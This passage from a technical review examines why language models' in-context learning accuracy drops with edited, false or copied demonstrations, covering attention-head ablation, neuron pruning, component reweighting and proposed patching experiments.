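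Every prompt had 32 demonstrations and an explicit instruction to classify sentiment. Qiu and colleagues replaced between none and all of the demonstrations with edited ones and averaged accuracy over 100 random draws. As a control, they replaced the sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." These are the results on ordinary test sentences, in percent:

| Model | Zero-shot | No edits | Half edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
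|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

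The paper's main text lists 96.4 and 98.2 percent as the two smaller Llama models' accuracies with unedited demonstrations, but the full results list these as zero-shot scores. With every demonstration edited, Llama 2 7B scored 39.5 points below its zero-shot accuracy, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 points below its own. The neutral facts reduced most models' accuracy much less, so the edited sentences did more than disrupt the prompt. Llama 2 7B is a partial exception because the neutral facts also lowered its accuracy well below the zero-shot score.

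The largest recent models were almost unaffected, and so was the older Llama 3.1 70B. But the test was very easy for them. Several models got everything right without examples, and the zero-shot scores are all consistent with a test set of only 110 sentences. Gemma 4 31B had more room to fall on hard logic puzzles, where it scored 85.9 percent with eight ordinary demonstrations and 84.6 percent when all eight contained distracting facts. This suggests that its robustness isn't only a ceiling effect.

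Qiu and colleagues attribute the harm to a contextual evidence shift, in which the edited examples change how the model infers it should read the test question. If every example is a negated sentence, two rules fit the labels. The model could judge the whole sentence, or it could find the evaluative word and give the opposite label. The second rule gives the right label for "can't say this film is wonderful" but the wrong one for ordinary praise.

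The same prompts with edited *test* sentences give more support to this idea:

| Model | Zero-shot | 32 ordinary demonstrations | 32 edited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

With edited demonstrations, Llama 2 7B scored 56.9 percent on ordinary sentences but 88.7 percent on edited ones, so it could still classify. Ordinary, correct demonstrations lowered its accuracy on edited sentences by 45.6 points. Ordinary reviews also fit the shortcut of judging a sentence by its evaluative word, which fails when the sentence is negated.

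An account based on weighing evidence has trouble explaining the results of the two smallest recent models. Edited demonstrations should have improved their accuracy on edited sentences, but it fell far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. With the same demonstrations, Qwen3.5 2B still got 92.1 percent of ordinary sentences right. If the edits are mostly negations, this model may be relying on the evaluative word even more than before, although all 32 labels in the prompt contradict that rule.

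### Similar wording and position

Edits did more harm when they closely resembled the original sentences. When Qiu and colleagues used much longer rewordings, accuracy fell less at low proportions of edited examples. This may be relevant to Banking77, where the prompt with selected examples included the messages most similar to the test message from each of the 77 intents. The messages from 76 of those intents had labels that were wrong for the test message. But accuracy was much higher with only the closest message from each intent than with the closest 70, so similarity alone can't explain the fall. The similar messages would have to do more harm as they accumulate, even though the later ones are less similar.

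The position of the edited examples also mattered, but in opposite ways for different models. With 28 of 32 demonstrations edited, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Edited examples at random positions | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.9 | 70.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5 | 85.2 | 92.8 |

Llama 2 7B did worst when the edited examples were closest to the test question, whereas Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they were at the start. An exact Bayesian would ignore the order of independent examples.

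Qiu and colleagues also compared attention maps from a smaller and a larger model on prompts with four ordinary demonstrations followed by 28 edited ones. Both models attended strongly to the most recent examples, but the larger model attended more to the four ordinary ones. This could help explain why larger models are more robust, though the maps don't show that the extra attention causes the better answers.

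### What the formula leaves open

To allow for position, Qiu and colleagues give each demonstration an implicit weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to one. The effective share of edited evidence is then the total weight of the edited demonstrations, $I$:

$$m = \sum_{i \in I} w_i$$

If all 32 examples had equal weight and 28 were edited, $m$ would be 0.875 wherever the edited ones appeared. To explain the position results, the weights must favor late examples in one model and early ones in the other. The weights are not attention scores, and nobody has measured them independently of accuracy, so one could fit almost any result by choosing them afterwards. Qiu and colleagues describe the formula as an "explanatory abstraction" rather than a complete mechanism.

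The experiment also keeps the number of examples at 32 and varies the mix. It shows that correct demonstrations can lower accuracy below the zero-shot level, but it doesn't test whether accuracy peaks and then declines as examples are added. A test of that would keep the share of edited examples constant while increasing the number of demonstrations from, say, 4 to 128. If accuracy rose and then fell, but didn't fall with ordinary demonstrations at the same counts, accumulating evidence for the wrong rule would be a good explanation for the decline.

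### Finding the evidence inside the model

To show that a mechanism inside the model follows the formula, researchers would need to find an internal quantity that tracks the odds between the intended rule and its competitor, and show that changing it changes the answer. The function vector is an obvious candidate. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) found that when a prompt mixes examples of two tasks, its task vector lies roughly on the line between the two tasks' own vectors, at a point that reflects the mix.

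Steering experiments also suggest the model may represent the odds in a simple way. Bigelow and colleagues found that adding a persona vector shifted the log-odds in proportion to the vector's strength, at least for moderate strengths, and that this shift added to the effect of the demonstrations. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. But vectors computed from prompts with several demonstrations had a weaker effect than those computed from a single question, even when scaled to the same length. This is odd if demonstrations simply push the model further along the persona vector's direction, and how the model updates the odds remains an open question.

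In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to predict, sentence by sentence, how happy or sad a model would rate a story, and changed those ratings by steering the model. Nobody has yet shown the same for misleading demonstrations.

The SST-2 prompts would suit such a test because ordinary and edited prompts have the same number of demonstrations and can end in the same test question. A researcher could first find the direction that separates "judge the sentence" from "reverse the evaluative word", using prompts that fit only one of the rules. As edited examples replace ordinary ones, the activations of Llama 2 7B should move toward the wrong rule, and move further when the edited examples come last. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B should move further when the edited examples come first.

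The researcher would then patch only this component from the ordinary prompt into the edited one. If accuracy returned from 57 percent to nearly 100, and the reverse patch caused the same errors as the edited examples, the results would show where in the network the shift in evidence is and how much it affects accuracy. The researcher would still need to find out which heads produce the shift, and whether they attend more to the edited examples or read different values from them. If the patch changed nothing, the harm would have to come from somewhere else, such as heads that copy labels regardless of the task.

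## The explanation from heads that follow wrong or copied answers

Some attention heads copy answers from the demonstrations. If a copied answer is wrong for the test question, the head makes the right answer less likely, and disabling the head should restore some accuracy. Researchers can test this explanation by ablation because it identifies particular heads or neurons. Most have done so using prompts with false demonstrations, but the large decline on Banking77 happened with correct ones.

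### False labels and late layers

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared correct demonstrations with false ones on 14 text classification datasets. In a false prompt, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all the sports articles might be labeled "business". The paper scored models by calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a general preference for one label. With two classes, a label counts as the model's choice if its probability is higher than its median over the dataset.

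As demonstrations accumulated, GPT-J's accuracy with false labels tended to fall further below its accuracy with correct ones, and the gap averaged 28 points at 40 demonstrations. Confusion alone doesn't explain this gap, because on tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the specific wrong label that the prompt implied about twice as often with 40 demonstrations as at the start.

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read off an answer after each layer. Through roughly the first half of GPT-J's 28 layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations had correct or false labels. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that "critical layer", accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with false ones. With false labels, the answer after layer 16 was more accurate than the final answer on all but one dataset. The researchers call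 this pattern overthinking.

To find out which late components were responsible, they set either the late heads or the late MLPs to zero. These are average accuracies in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Model | False labels, intact | Late heads off | Late MLPs off | Correct labels, intact | Late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
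| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, switching off the late heads recovers 10 of the 28 points and loses about one point when the labels are correct. GPT-2 XL shows a smaller version of this pattern. In GPT-NeoX neither ablation helps, so the evidence for late heads comes from two of the three models.

### False induction heads

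Halawi and colleagues then looked for single heads that read labels from demonstrations of the same class as the test text. With $C$ labels, and $\alpha_h(y_i)$ for the attention that head $h$ gives to the label of demonstration $i$, the prefix-matching score is

$$\mathrm{PM}_h = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} \alpha_h(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} \alpha_h(y_i)$$

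A head that attends equally to all labels scores zero if the classes are balanced. The researchers picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J on a toy task (sorting words into plants, sports and animals) and disabled them on the 14 real datasets. This closed 39 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with false ones on average, while disabling five random heads barely narrowed it. Disabling the top five also lowered accuracy with correct labels, which narrows the gap too, but only by 1.3 points on average, though by 6 on a hate speech dataset. On the toy task, the five heads raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one. For random sets of five heads, the difference was about zero.

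Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads, but the same attention pattern copies the right answer when the labels are correct. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports a similar case in a transformer that solves algebra problems. A single head did most of the copying, and it promoted answers from both true facts and false ones that the researchers had inserted.

One could also object that a model that follows consistently shifted labels is behaving correctly, since the prompt defines a new task. Halawi and colleagues partly answer this with a version of the film review task in which "A" and "B" replace "Positive" and "Negative". Early layers beat chance with the real words but not with the letters, so they must be using the words' ordinary meaning. This result doesn't show whether the late heads make a mistake or learn a new mapping.

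Later work suggests that these heads learn a mapping. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that identify the available labels from heads that learn which texts go with which label. When the researchers scrambled or reversed the mapping in the prompt, disabling the mapping heads left accuracy unchanged or improved it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) relates false induction heads to heads that pick up an invented rule, such as addition in which every sum is one too high. It also identifies two other groups of heads that help process false demonstrations, so five heads are probably not the whole mechanism.

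### One corrupted example among eight

In Halawi and colleagues' main experiment every label is false. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted only one demonstration out of four, six or eight. In one of their two tasks, the model has to work out which operation the question mark stands for:

```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5        corrupted (subtraction)
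9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 =
```

The right answer is 9, and the corrupted rule gives 3. In the other task, the model learns what made-up words mean, and one example gives a wrong translation. Without examples, the four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models guess the operation at about chance level and almost never translate the words correctly, so they can't rely on what they already know.

A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. The drop depended on the example's position in the prompt, and accuracy still fell when the prompt also held seven correct examples. When corruption turned a right answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81 percent of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. But the task has only two wrong operations, so a model that picked between them at random would follow the corrupted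 rule half the time.

Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether a rule appears in the demonstrations. With one corrupted example, the probes detected both the correct rule and the corrupted example's rule, most clearly from the early and middle layers. This is weaker evidence of an internal conflict than it seems, because both rules appear in the prompt, and the probes' training data included prompts in which only one of four examples followed the rule.

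The logit lens results are more informative. The prompt in this test asked for the name of the operation, and neither rule had a noticeable probability until late in the network. At the latest layer shown, corruption lowered the probability of the correct rule from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the corrupted rule from 0 to 0.22. Jiao and colleagues therefore propose two stages, in which early and middle heads introduce the conflict and late heads fail to resolve it.

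### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

For the first stage, they looked for heads that attend strongly to one demonstration and whose output changes a lot when that demonstration is corrupted. Both quantities come from the token just before the answer. For head $h$ and demonstration $p$, with tokens $D_p$,

$$A_h^{(p)} = \frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{t\in D_p}\alpha_h(t), \qquad S_h^{(p)} = \frac{\lVert o_h^{\text{corrupt}} - o_h^{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert o_h^{\text{clean}}\rVert + \epsilon}$$

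where $\alpha_h(t)$ is the attention to token $t$, $o_h$ is the head's output, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The vulnerability score is the product $A_h^{(p)} S_h^{(p)}$.

For the second stage, the susceptibility score measures how much of its preference for the correct rule $r^*$ over the corrupted rule $r'$ a head loses. Jiao and colleagues define it in words. If $g_h(r)$ is the head's direct contribution to the logit of rule $r$, the definition amounts to

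$$\big[g_h(r^*) - g_h(r')\big]_{\text{clean}} - \big[g_h(r^*) - g_h(r')\big]_{\text{corrupt}}$$

If a head favors addition over subtraction by 2 logits in the clean prompt and subtraction over addition by 0.5 logits in the corrupted one, it scores 2.5. In Qwen3-4B, most vulnerability heads lie in the early and middle layers, before layer 30, and most susceptible heads lie in the final layers.

The table shows how masking the top 5, 8 or 10 heads changed accuracy on corrupted arithmetic prompts, in percent of the original accuracy:

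| Model | Heads masked | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Vulnerability | +1.6 | +4.9 | +8.5 |
| | Susceptible | +10.3 | +8.4 | +8.2 |
| | Random | −0.9 | −2.3 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Vulnerability | +1.9 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| | Susceptible | +1.6 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| | Random | −0.4 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Vulnerability | 0.0 | +11.1 | +8.2 |
| | Susceptible | +0.9 | +4.3 | +1.3 |
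| | Random | −0.7 | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vulnerability | +3.9 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| | Susceptible | +1.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| | Random | −0.9 | −2.6 | −4.9 |

Masking the chosen heads works better than masking random ones in every column, which is good evidence that the chosen heads cause some of the harm. But the gains are relative, so the largest would take a model from 60 percent to about 67 percent. Only two of the 24 results exceed 10 percent. The benefit also depends heavily on the number of heads masked. In Llama 3.2 3B, masking five vulnerability heads has no effect, while masking eight gives the best result in the table. Qwen3-4B, which follows the corrupted rule most clearly, gains less than 2 percent.

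Other checks support a link between the stages. Masking vulnerability heads lowered the susceptibility scores of two top late heads in Qwen3-4B more than masking random heads did. Ten of that model's top 20 susceptible heads were the same on both tasks, compared with four of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Jiao and colleagues also masked the susceptible heads they had found on the made-up words, which raised accuracy on corrupted arithmetic prompts by an average of 3.8 percent across models.

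A head can get a high susceptibility score without being faulty. Suppose a head averages the evidence from four demonstrations, giving each equal weight. In the clean prompt, all its support goes to addition. With one corrupted example, addition gets three quarters of the support and subtraction one quarter. The head's preference for addition over subtraction drops by half, which gives it a high score. Masking such a head should lower accuracy when all the examples are correct, but Jiao and colleagues report ablations only for corrupted prompts.

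### Copied answers when every demonstration is correct

A model can give a wrong answer by copying the answer from a correct demonstration. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) give the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", where the task is to count vowels. The correct answer is 3, and they call an answer of 2 or 5 a copying error. Copying bias is the tendency to make such errors.

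They traced the errors to neurons, the individual units of an MLP, with integrated gradients. This method raises a neuron's weights gradually from zero to their real value $\hat w_j$ and adds up how much a chosen quantity responds along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}(w_j) = \hat w_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\lvert\Delta(\alpha \hat w_j)\rvert}{\partial w_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\Delta$ is the probability of the copied answer minus the probability of the right one. Ali and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 vowel-counting prompts, then set the top 3 to 8 percent in a single layer to zero. On a set of word-form tasks, such as making plurals, Llama 3 8B improved from 68 to 73 percent with one example and from 89 to 90 with four. BLOOM-560M improved from 35 to 42 percent with one example and from 50 to 59 with four. Pruning random neurons did not consistently help. The pruned models also produced better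 task vectors, which suggests that the removed neurons had interfered with recognizing the task.

These results don't justify the name "copying neurons". The neurons may make copying more likely, but some other component must do it, because only attention heads can fetch an answer from a demonstration. In several of the models, the pruned neurons are in the very first layer. Pruning also made the most important induction heads slightly more influential.

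Copying errors seem to become more common as examples accumulate. These are their shares of all Llama 3 8B's errors, in percent:

| | 1 shot | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 10 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Counting objects, after pruning | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Counting vowels | 84 | 50 | 69 | 79 |

But a longer prompt contains more answers, so a random wrong answer is more likely to match one of them. If the vowel counts run from 1 to 8 and the demonstrations show $k$ different wrong ones, a random error matches with probability $k/7$, which rises from 14 percent with one shot to 57 percent with four. The model copies much more often than chance with one example, but the excess shrinks from 70 points to about 22 with four. The rise on object counting could likewise come from chance matches.

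Ali and colleagues also tested two small models with up to 64 examples. Pruning kept helping, but its benefit gradually shrank, and they conclude that copying bias naturally diminishes as examples accumulate. To explain why accuracy declines past its peak, copying bias would have to grow instead. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that going from one to five examples improved accuracy on most tasks, both for an ordinary model and for variants trained to rely less on copying.

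The strongest reply to the idea that copying heads block the right answer comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*. Their prompts define four endings, show three of the four combinations, and ask for the fourth:

```
small dap = dap-il            big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um              many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
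big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

The correct answer under the definitions is "wug-or-nak", but copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three showed no clear preference. Size alone did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not.

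Yang and colleagues then disabled the five heads that pushed hardest toward the copied answer. In several models, this lowered the probability of copying but did not remove the preference for the copied answer. Blocking the answer position from attending to the copied ending had a much larger effect than disabling any set of five heads, so many components must contribute to copying. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model further with a penalty that cut ten copying heads' attention to that ending almost to zero. The model still never produced the right form, so copying had not been masking a correct answer.

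This is a serious problem for explaining a loss on tasks the model could never do. A decline past the peak is different, because the model gave the right answer with fewer examples. Disabling the copying heads could be enough to restore that answer.

Harm can also be concentrated in a few heads when the prompt contains no false or competing answer. Kukreja and colleagues ranked heads by multiplying the attention each gave to an irrelevant prefix by how much of its direct support for the right answer it lost. Blocking about ten of these "intrusion heads" from attending to the prefix recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy on average over four tasks. The heads promoted words from the prefix, but their support for the right answer fell mainly because they contributed less from the question. This head-level explanation is therefore partly the attention explanation, applied to the heads where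 the loss matters.

### Components that do worse than chance

The logits are a sum of contributions from all the heads and MLPs, so each component can "vote" on its own. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts are Greater Than Sums*, measured how often each component's largest contribution went to the right label. They used eight classification tasks with three or four correctly labeled demonstrations. These are average accuracies in percent, where chance is 41.7:

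| Model | Whole model | Best component | Worst component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.2 | 66.6 | 24.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0 | 76.7 | 16.7 |

Chang and colleagues picked the best and worst components by their test accuracy, which makes the best ones look slightly better than they are. But luck can't explain why one component in Llama 2 7B got only 3 percent right on news articles with four equally common labels. A component that is wrong so consistently must contain good information about which label is right. Component accuracies also correlated across different sets of demonstrations, at 0.79 on average.

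A component that votes against the right answer doesn't necessarily cause errors. If the rest of the model favors the right label by 5 logits and this component subtracts 2, the answer is still right, only less confident. To see whether different weights would help, Chang and colleagues learned a weight $w_j$ for each component's contribution:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_j w_j\, W_U c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the output of component $j$ after the final normalization, and an ordinary model has $w_j = 1$ throughout. With 24 labeled examples, this component reweighting puts three or four in the prompt and uses the rest to learn the weights. The comparison below includes calibration, which learns only one weight per label:

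| Model | 3–4 shots | 12 shots | 24 shots | Calibration, 24 examples | Reweighting, 24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.2 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7 | 73.1 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 77.8 |

Reweighting performs best in every row, but calibration alone achieves about three quarters of reweighting's gain over the short prompt. Much of the problem may therefore be a bias toward certain labels. Between 23 and 29 percent of the components each predicted a single label for the entire test set.

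Mistral's accuracy declines with more correct demonstrations. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it falls from 80.5 to 79.1 to 75.6 percent, with a standard deviation of under 2 points across 15 prompts. On a set of science questions it falls from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, but the 24-shot results vary greatly. Chang and colleagues applied reweighting only to the short prompts, not the 24-shot ones, so it doesn't show that bad components caused these declines.

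### When more correct examples could do harm

Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets, even with correct demonstrations. They also mention a net benefit from removing GPT-2 XL's late layers, but in their table accuracy with correct labels falls slightly, from 54.2 to 53.7 percent. The masking experiment in Llama 3.3 70B blocked the demonstrations in every head at once, so it can't show which heads are responsible. Copying could explain a decline with correct examples only if something about it got worse as more examples were added.

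More demonstrations might simply give copying heads more to copy. In classification with random examples, this shouldn't matter much. Suppose a head gives demonstrations of the right class $e^{\delta}$ times as much attention as others, and the prompt contains equally many from each of $C$ classes. The right label's share of the attention to labels is then

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + C - 1}$$

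which doesn't depend on the number of examples. The share falls if examples from the wrong classes resemble the test text, because that makes $\delta$ smaller. With the 77 labels of Banking77, a drop in $\delta$ from 6 to 4 would halve the share, from 84 to 42 percent. This could help explain why similar examples did so much worse than random ones.

On mathematics problems, nearly every answer in the demonstrations is wrong for the test question. But a head that spreads its attention over 100 answers instead of 10 gives each one less support, so adding examples should make copying more harmful only if a single demonstration attracts most of the attention. This might happen because a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match to the test question. It may explain why Ministral often gave a demonstration's answer after long solutions to similar problems, but nobody has looked for the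 heads behind those errors.

Alternatively, a longer prompt might be more likely to include an atypical example, one that is correct but suggests the wrong rule. If 2 percent of the available examples are atypical, the chance of drawing at least one is 15 percent with 8 demonstrations, 48 percent with 32 and 92 percent with 128. If drawing one or more always lowered the score by 16 points, the average loss would be about 2 points with 8 demonstrations, 8 with 32 and 15 with 128.

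This explanation works only if one bad example does the same damage however many good ones surround it. If the damage depends on the share of bad examples, which stays at 2 percent, adding more examples doesn't change it on average. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-J's accuracy changed smoothly with the proportion of false labels, falling by 12 points when half were false and 28 when all were, which suggests that the share matters. The losses Jiao and colleagues found at eight shots don't settle the question, because one in eight is still a large share. Settling it would require testing prompts with one corrupted example in 128.

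Researchers could test this explanation on Jiao and colleagues' baseline, which uses only correct demonstrations. Llama 3.2 3B got 83 percent of the arithmetic questions right at four shots, 69 percent at six and 75 percent at eight. The task has only 60 distinct questions, so the dip could be noise. If the dip persists with more questions, researchers could mask the heads already identified in this model and test it at both four and six shots. If masking improved accuracy at six shots but not at four, that would be the first good evidence that these heads cause a decline when every example is correct.

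## What a component-level explanation would have to show

To explain a decline by what happens inside the model, a study has to compare several shot counts, find that accuracy reliably falls with correct demonstrations, and change particular components to see whether accuracy recovers. The table covers the main internal studies, all described earlier except *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026). That study gave six models eight demonstrations that all had the same label, then a test item that needed the other one. Accuracy was at most 12 percent.

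| Study | Shot counts compared | Reliable decline with correct examples? | Changed named components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* | 0 to 10 | No, accuracy rises | Yes, heads |
| *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* | 3 to 20 | No | Yes, function-vector heads |
| Gao and Gao | 4 to 18 | No, accuracy rises | Yes, heads |
| *Shared Lexical Task Representations* | Several | No, accuracy rises | Yes, heads |
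| Ali and colleagues | 1 to 64 | No | Yes, neurons |
| Halawi and colleagues | 0 to 40 | No, the labels were false | Yes, heads |
| Jiao and colleagues | 4, 6 and 8 | No, one example was false | Yes, heads |
| *In-Context Fixation* | 8 and 16 | No, all labels were the same | Yes, layers and heads |
| Ovcharov | Zero-shot and one few-shot prompt | No, a loss of 5 texts in 204 | No, all heads at once |
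| Yuan and colleagues | Up to several hundred | Small, 0.6 to 1.4 points | No, attention throughout the model |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 1 to 9 windows | Yes, but only with parallel windows | No, attention throughout the model |
| Chang and colleagues | 3–4, 12 and 24 | Yes, in one model on one task | Yes, but only at 3–4 shots |

None of these studies does all three, and no other published study seems to. Chang and colleagues come closest, but they reweighted components only in the short prompts, not in the longer ones where Mistral 7B did worse. Most of the other studies used tasks on which accuracy rises or stays level as examples are added. In *The Structural Attention Tax* (2026), for example, two models' accuracy on three question-answering datasets varied by at most 3 points between 1 and 7 demonstrations, so there was no decline to explain.

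### What the rival explanations predict

The explanations disagree on four questions, and a different measurement would decide each one:

| Question | Deciding measurement | If the first answer is right | If the second answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length or content? | Accuracy when neutral text makes the best prompt as long as the worse one | Falls as far as with real demonstrations | Stays at the peak |
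| Lost attention or wrong evidence? | Accuracy after changing (a) only the question's share of attention, (b) only what heads read from the demonstrations | Only (a) helps | (b) helps, and (a) may help too |
| The same heads or new ones? | Every head's causal effect at both shot counts | Heads that mattered at the peak account for the loss | Heads with almost no effect at the peak account for it |
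| Damaged task vector or failed readout? | Accuracy after swapping function vectors between prompts | The long prompt's vector works badly in a zero-shot prompt, and the short prompt's vector repairs the long prompt | The long prompt's vector works well in a zero-shot prompt, and the short prompt's vector repairs nothing |

Length and lost attention can both be correct explanations, because length is a property of the prompt and lost attention is a change inside the model. A longer prompt might hurt performance by taking attention away from the question. Identifying which property of the prompt causes the harm would therefore still leave open what changes inside the model.

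Testing whether accuracy falls because the question loses attention takes two interventions. The first lowers $\lambda$, the share of attention on the demonstrations, to its value at the accuracy peak. This gives the question more weight but also weakens any misleading evidence, so a recovery in accuracy could be explained by either change. The second keeps $\lambda$ at its high value and replaces $o_D$, what the head reads from the demonstrations, with the one from the peak. If that restores accuracy, the problem is what the demonstrations contribute.

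To answer the question about heads, a researcher should compare the heads' scores rather than count the heads above a cutoff. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* reports stable heads from 4 to 10 demonstrations, but this doesn't establish which heads matter at 128.

Dwivedi and Soni argue from the shape of the accuracy curve. They reason that diluted attention should lower accuracy steadily, so another process must explain Llama 3.3 70B's partial recovery. That is reasonable, but the curve's shape alone can't identify the process, and two opposing processes can add up to almost any curve.

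### A standard of proof

According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the case for a circuit is strong when several kinds of evidence agree. Patching the circuit brings the behavior back, and disabling it removes the behavior. A simplified version of the circuit still does the job, and the results hold on examples that played no part in finding it. For a decline between, say, 16 and 128 shots, the procedure could look like this:

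1. Replicate the decline on nested prompts, where the 128-shot prompt contains all 16 demonstrations of the shorter one. If the 112 new demonstrations go in front, the original 16 stay equally close to the question, but the model now processes them in the light of the new ones. If the new ones go in between, the activations at the original 16 don't change at all, but they are further from the question. It is worth running both versions, with many random sets of demonstrations.
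2. Choose the peak on one set of questions and measure the decline on another.
3. Lengthen the 16-shot prompt to the full length with three kinds of control text, and measure accuracy with each. Irrelevant prose keeps only the length. Demonstrations of an unrelated task also keep the layout. Extra demonstrations with shuffled outputs keep the vocabulary and the label counts as well, but they add false evidence, so a fall with these alone doesn't implicate length.
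4. At every shot count, measure each component's output, its attention and its causal effect on the same questions.
5. Patch the suspected components from the 16-shot run into the 128-shot run, and from the 128-shot run into the 16-shot run.
6. Do the same with random components from the same layers.
7. Repeat the experiment on other tasks and in other models.

Different sets of demonstrations are needed because a few unlucky ones can distort how performance appears to change with the number of examples. Llama 4 Scout did better with zero or two examples than with one or three, and Dwivedi and Soni suspect that this reflects the particular demonstrations more than their number.

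The second step guards against an apparent decline caused by picking the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose a researcher tests eight shot counts with 400 fresh questions each, and true accuracy is 75 percent at all of them. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the highest of the eight will be about 3 points above the true accuracy on average. The researcher will then see a drop of about 3 points, on average, from the peak to the longest prompt, although true accuracy is the same at both.

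Skipping the fourth step and extrapolating from short prompts is also risky. Gao and Gao used prompts with 12 demonstrations to fit a formula for how much their reader heads attend to matching demonstrations. The formula was fairly accurate for prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen3-4B. With 18 demonstrations, the median error was 0.15, and the formula overestimated the attention for more than 90 percent of heads. It failed because extra matching demonstrations mostly divide up a fixed share of attention, as described earlier. Since this happened with only six more demonstrations than the formula was fitted on, measurements at 10 shots are a poor guide to behavior at 128.

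For the last step, different heads can have the same role in different models. Gao and Gao count a finding as replicated if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, while the matched control stays within the noise. They allow the effect size to differ.

### Why a gain in accuracy isn't enough

Removing heads can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the number of demonstrations. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) searches for small sets of heads whose removal improves performance on a particular task. In SmolLM3, removing the best set raised accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. Most other gains were 1 to 2 points, but even gains this small could be mistaken for the repair of a small decline caused by added demonstrations.

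A researcher therefore has to remove the same heads at the peak too. Suppose accuracy peaks at 80 percent with 16 examples and falls to 70 percent with 128, and removing the heads raises 128-shot accuracy to 76. If removal also raises 16-shot accuracy to 86, the gap is still 10 points and the heads don't explain it. If 16-shot accuracy stays at 80, the heads account for 6 of the 10 points. Heads that are useful in ordinary prompts can look harmful in others, as the mapping heads in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* sometimes did when labels were scrambled or reversed.

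Testing a patch only on prompts that the model answered wrongly can also exaggerate its benefit, because accuracy on those prompts starts at zero and cannot fall. *Shared Lexical Task Representations* tested on such prompts, patching in the average outputs of task heads from prompts that the model had answered correctly. This repaired some of the answers. Measuring the patch's net effect would also require applying it to prompts that the model gets right and counting how many answers it breaks.

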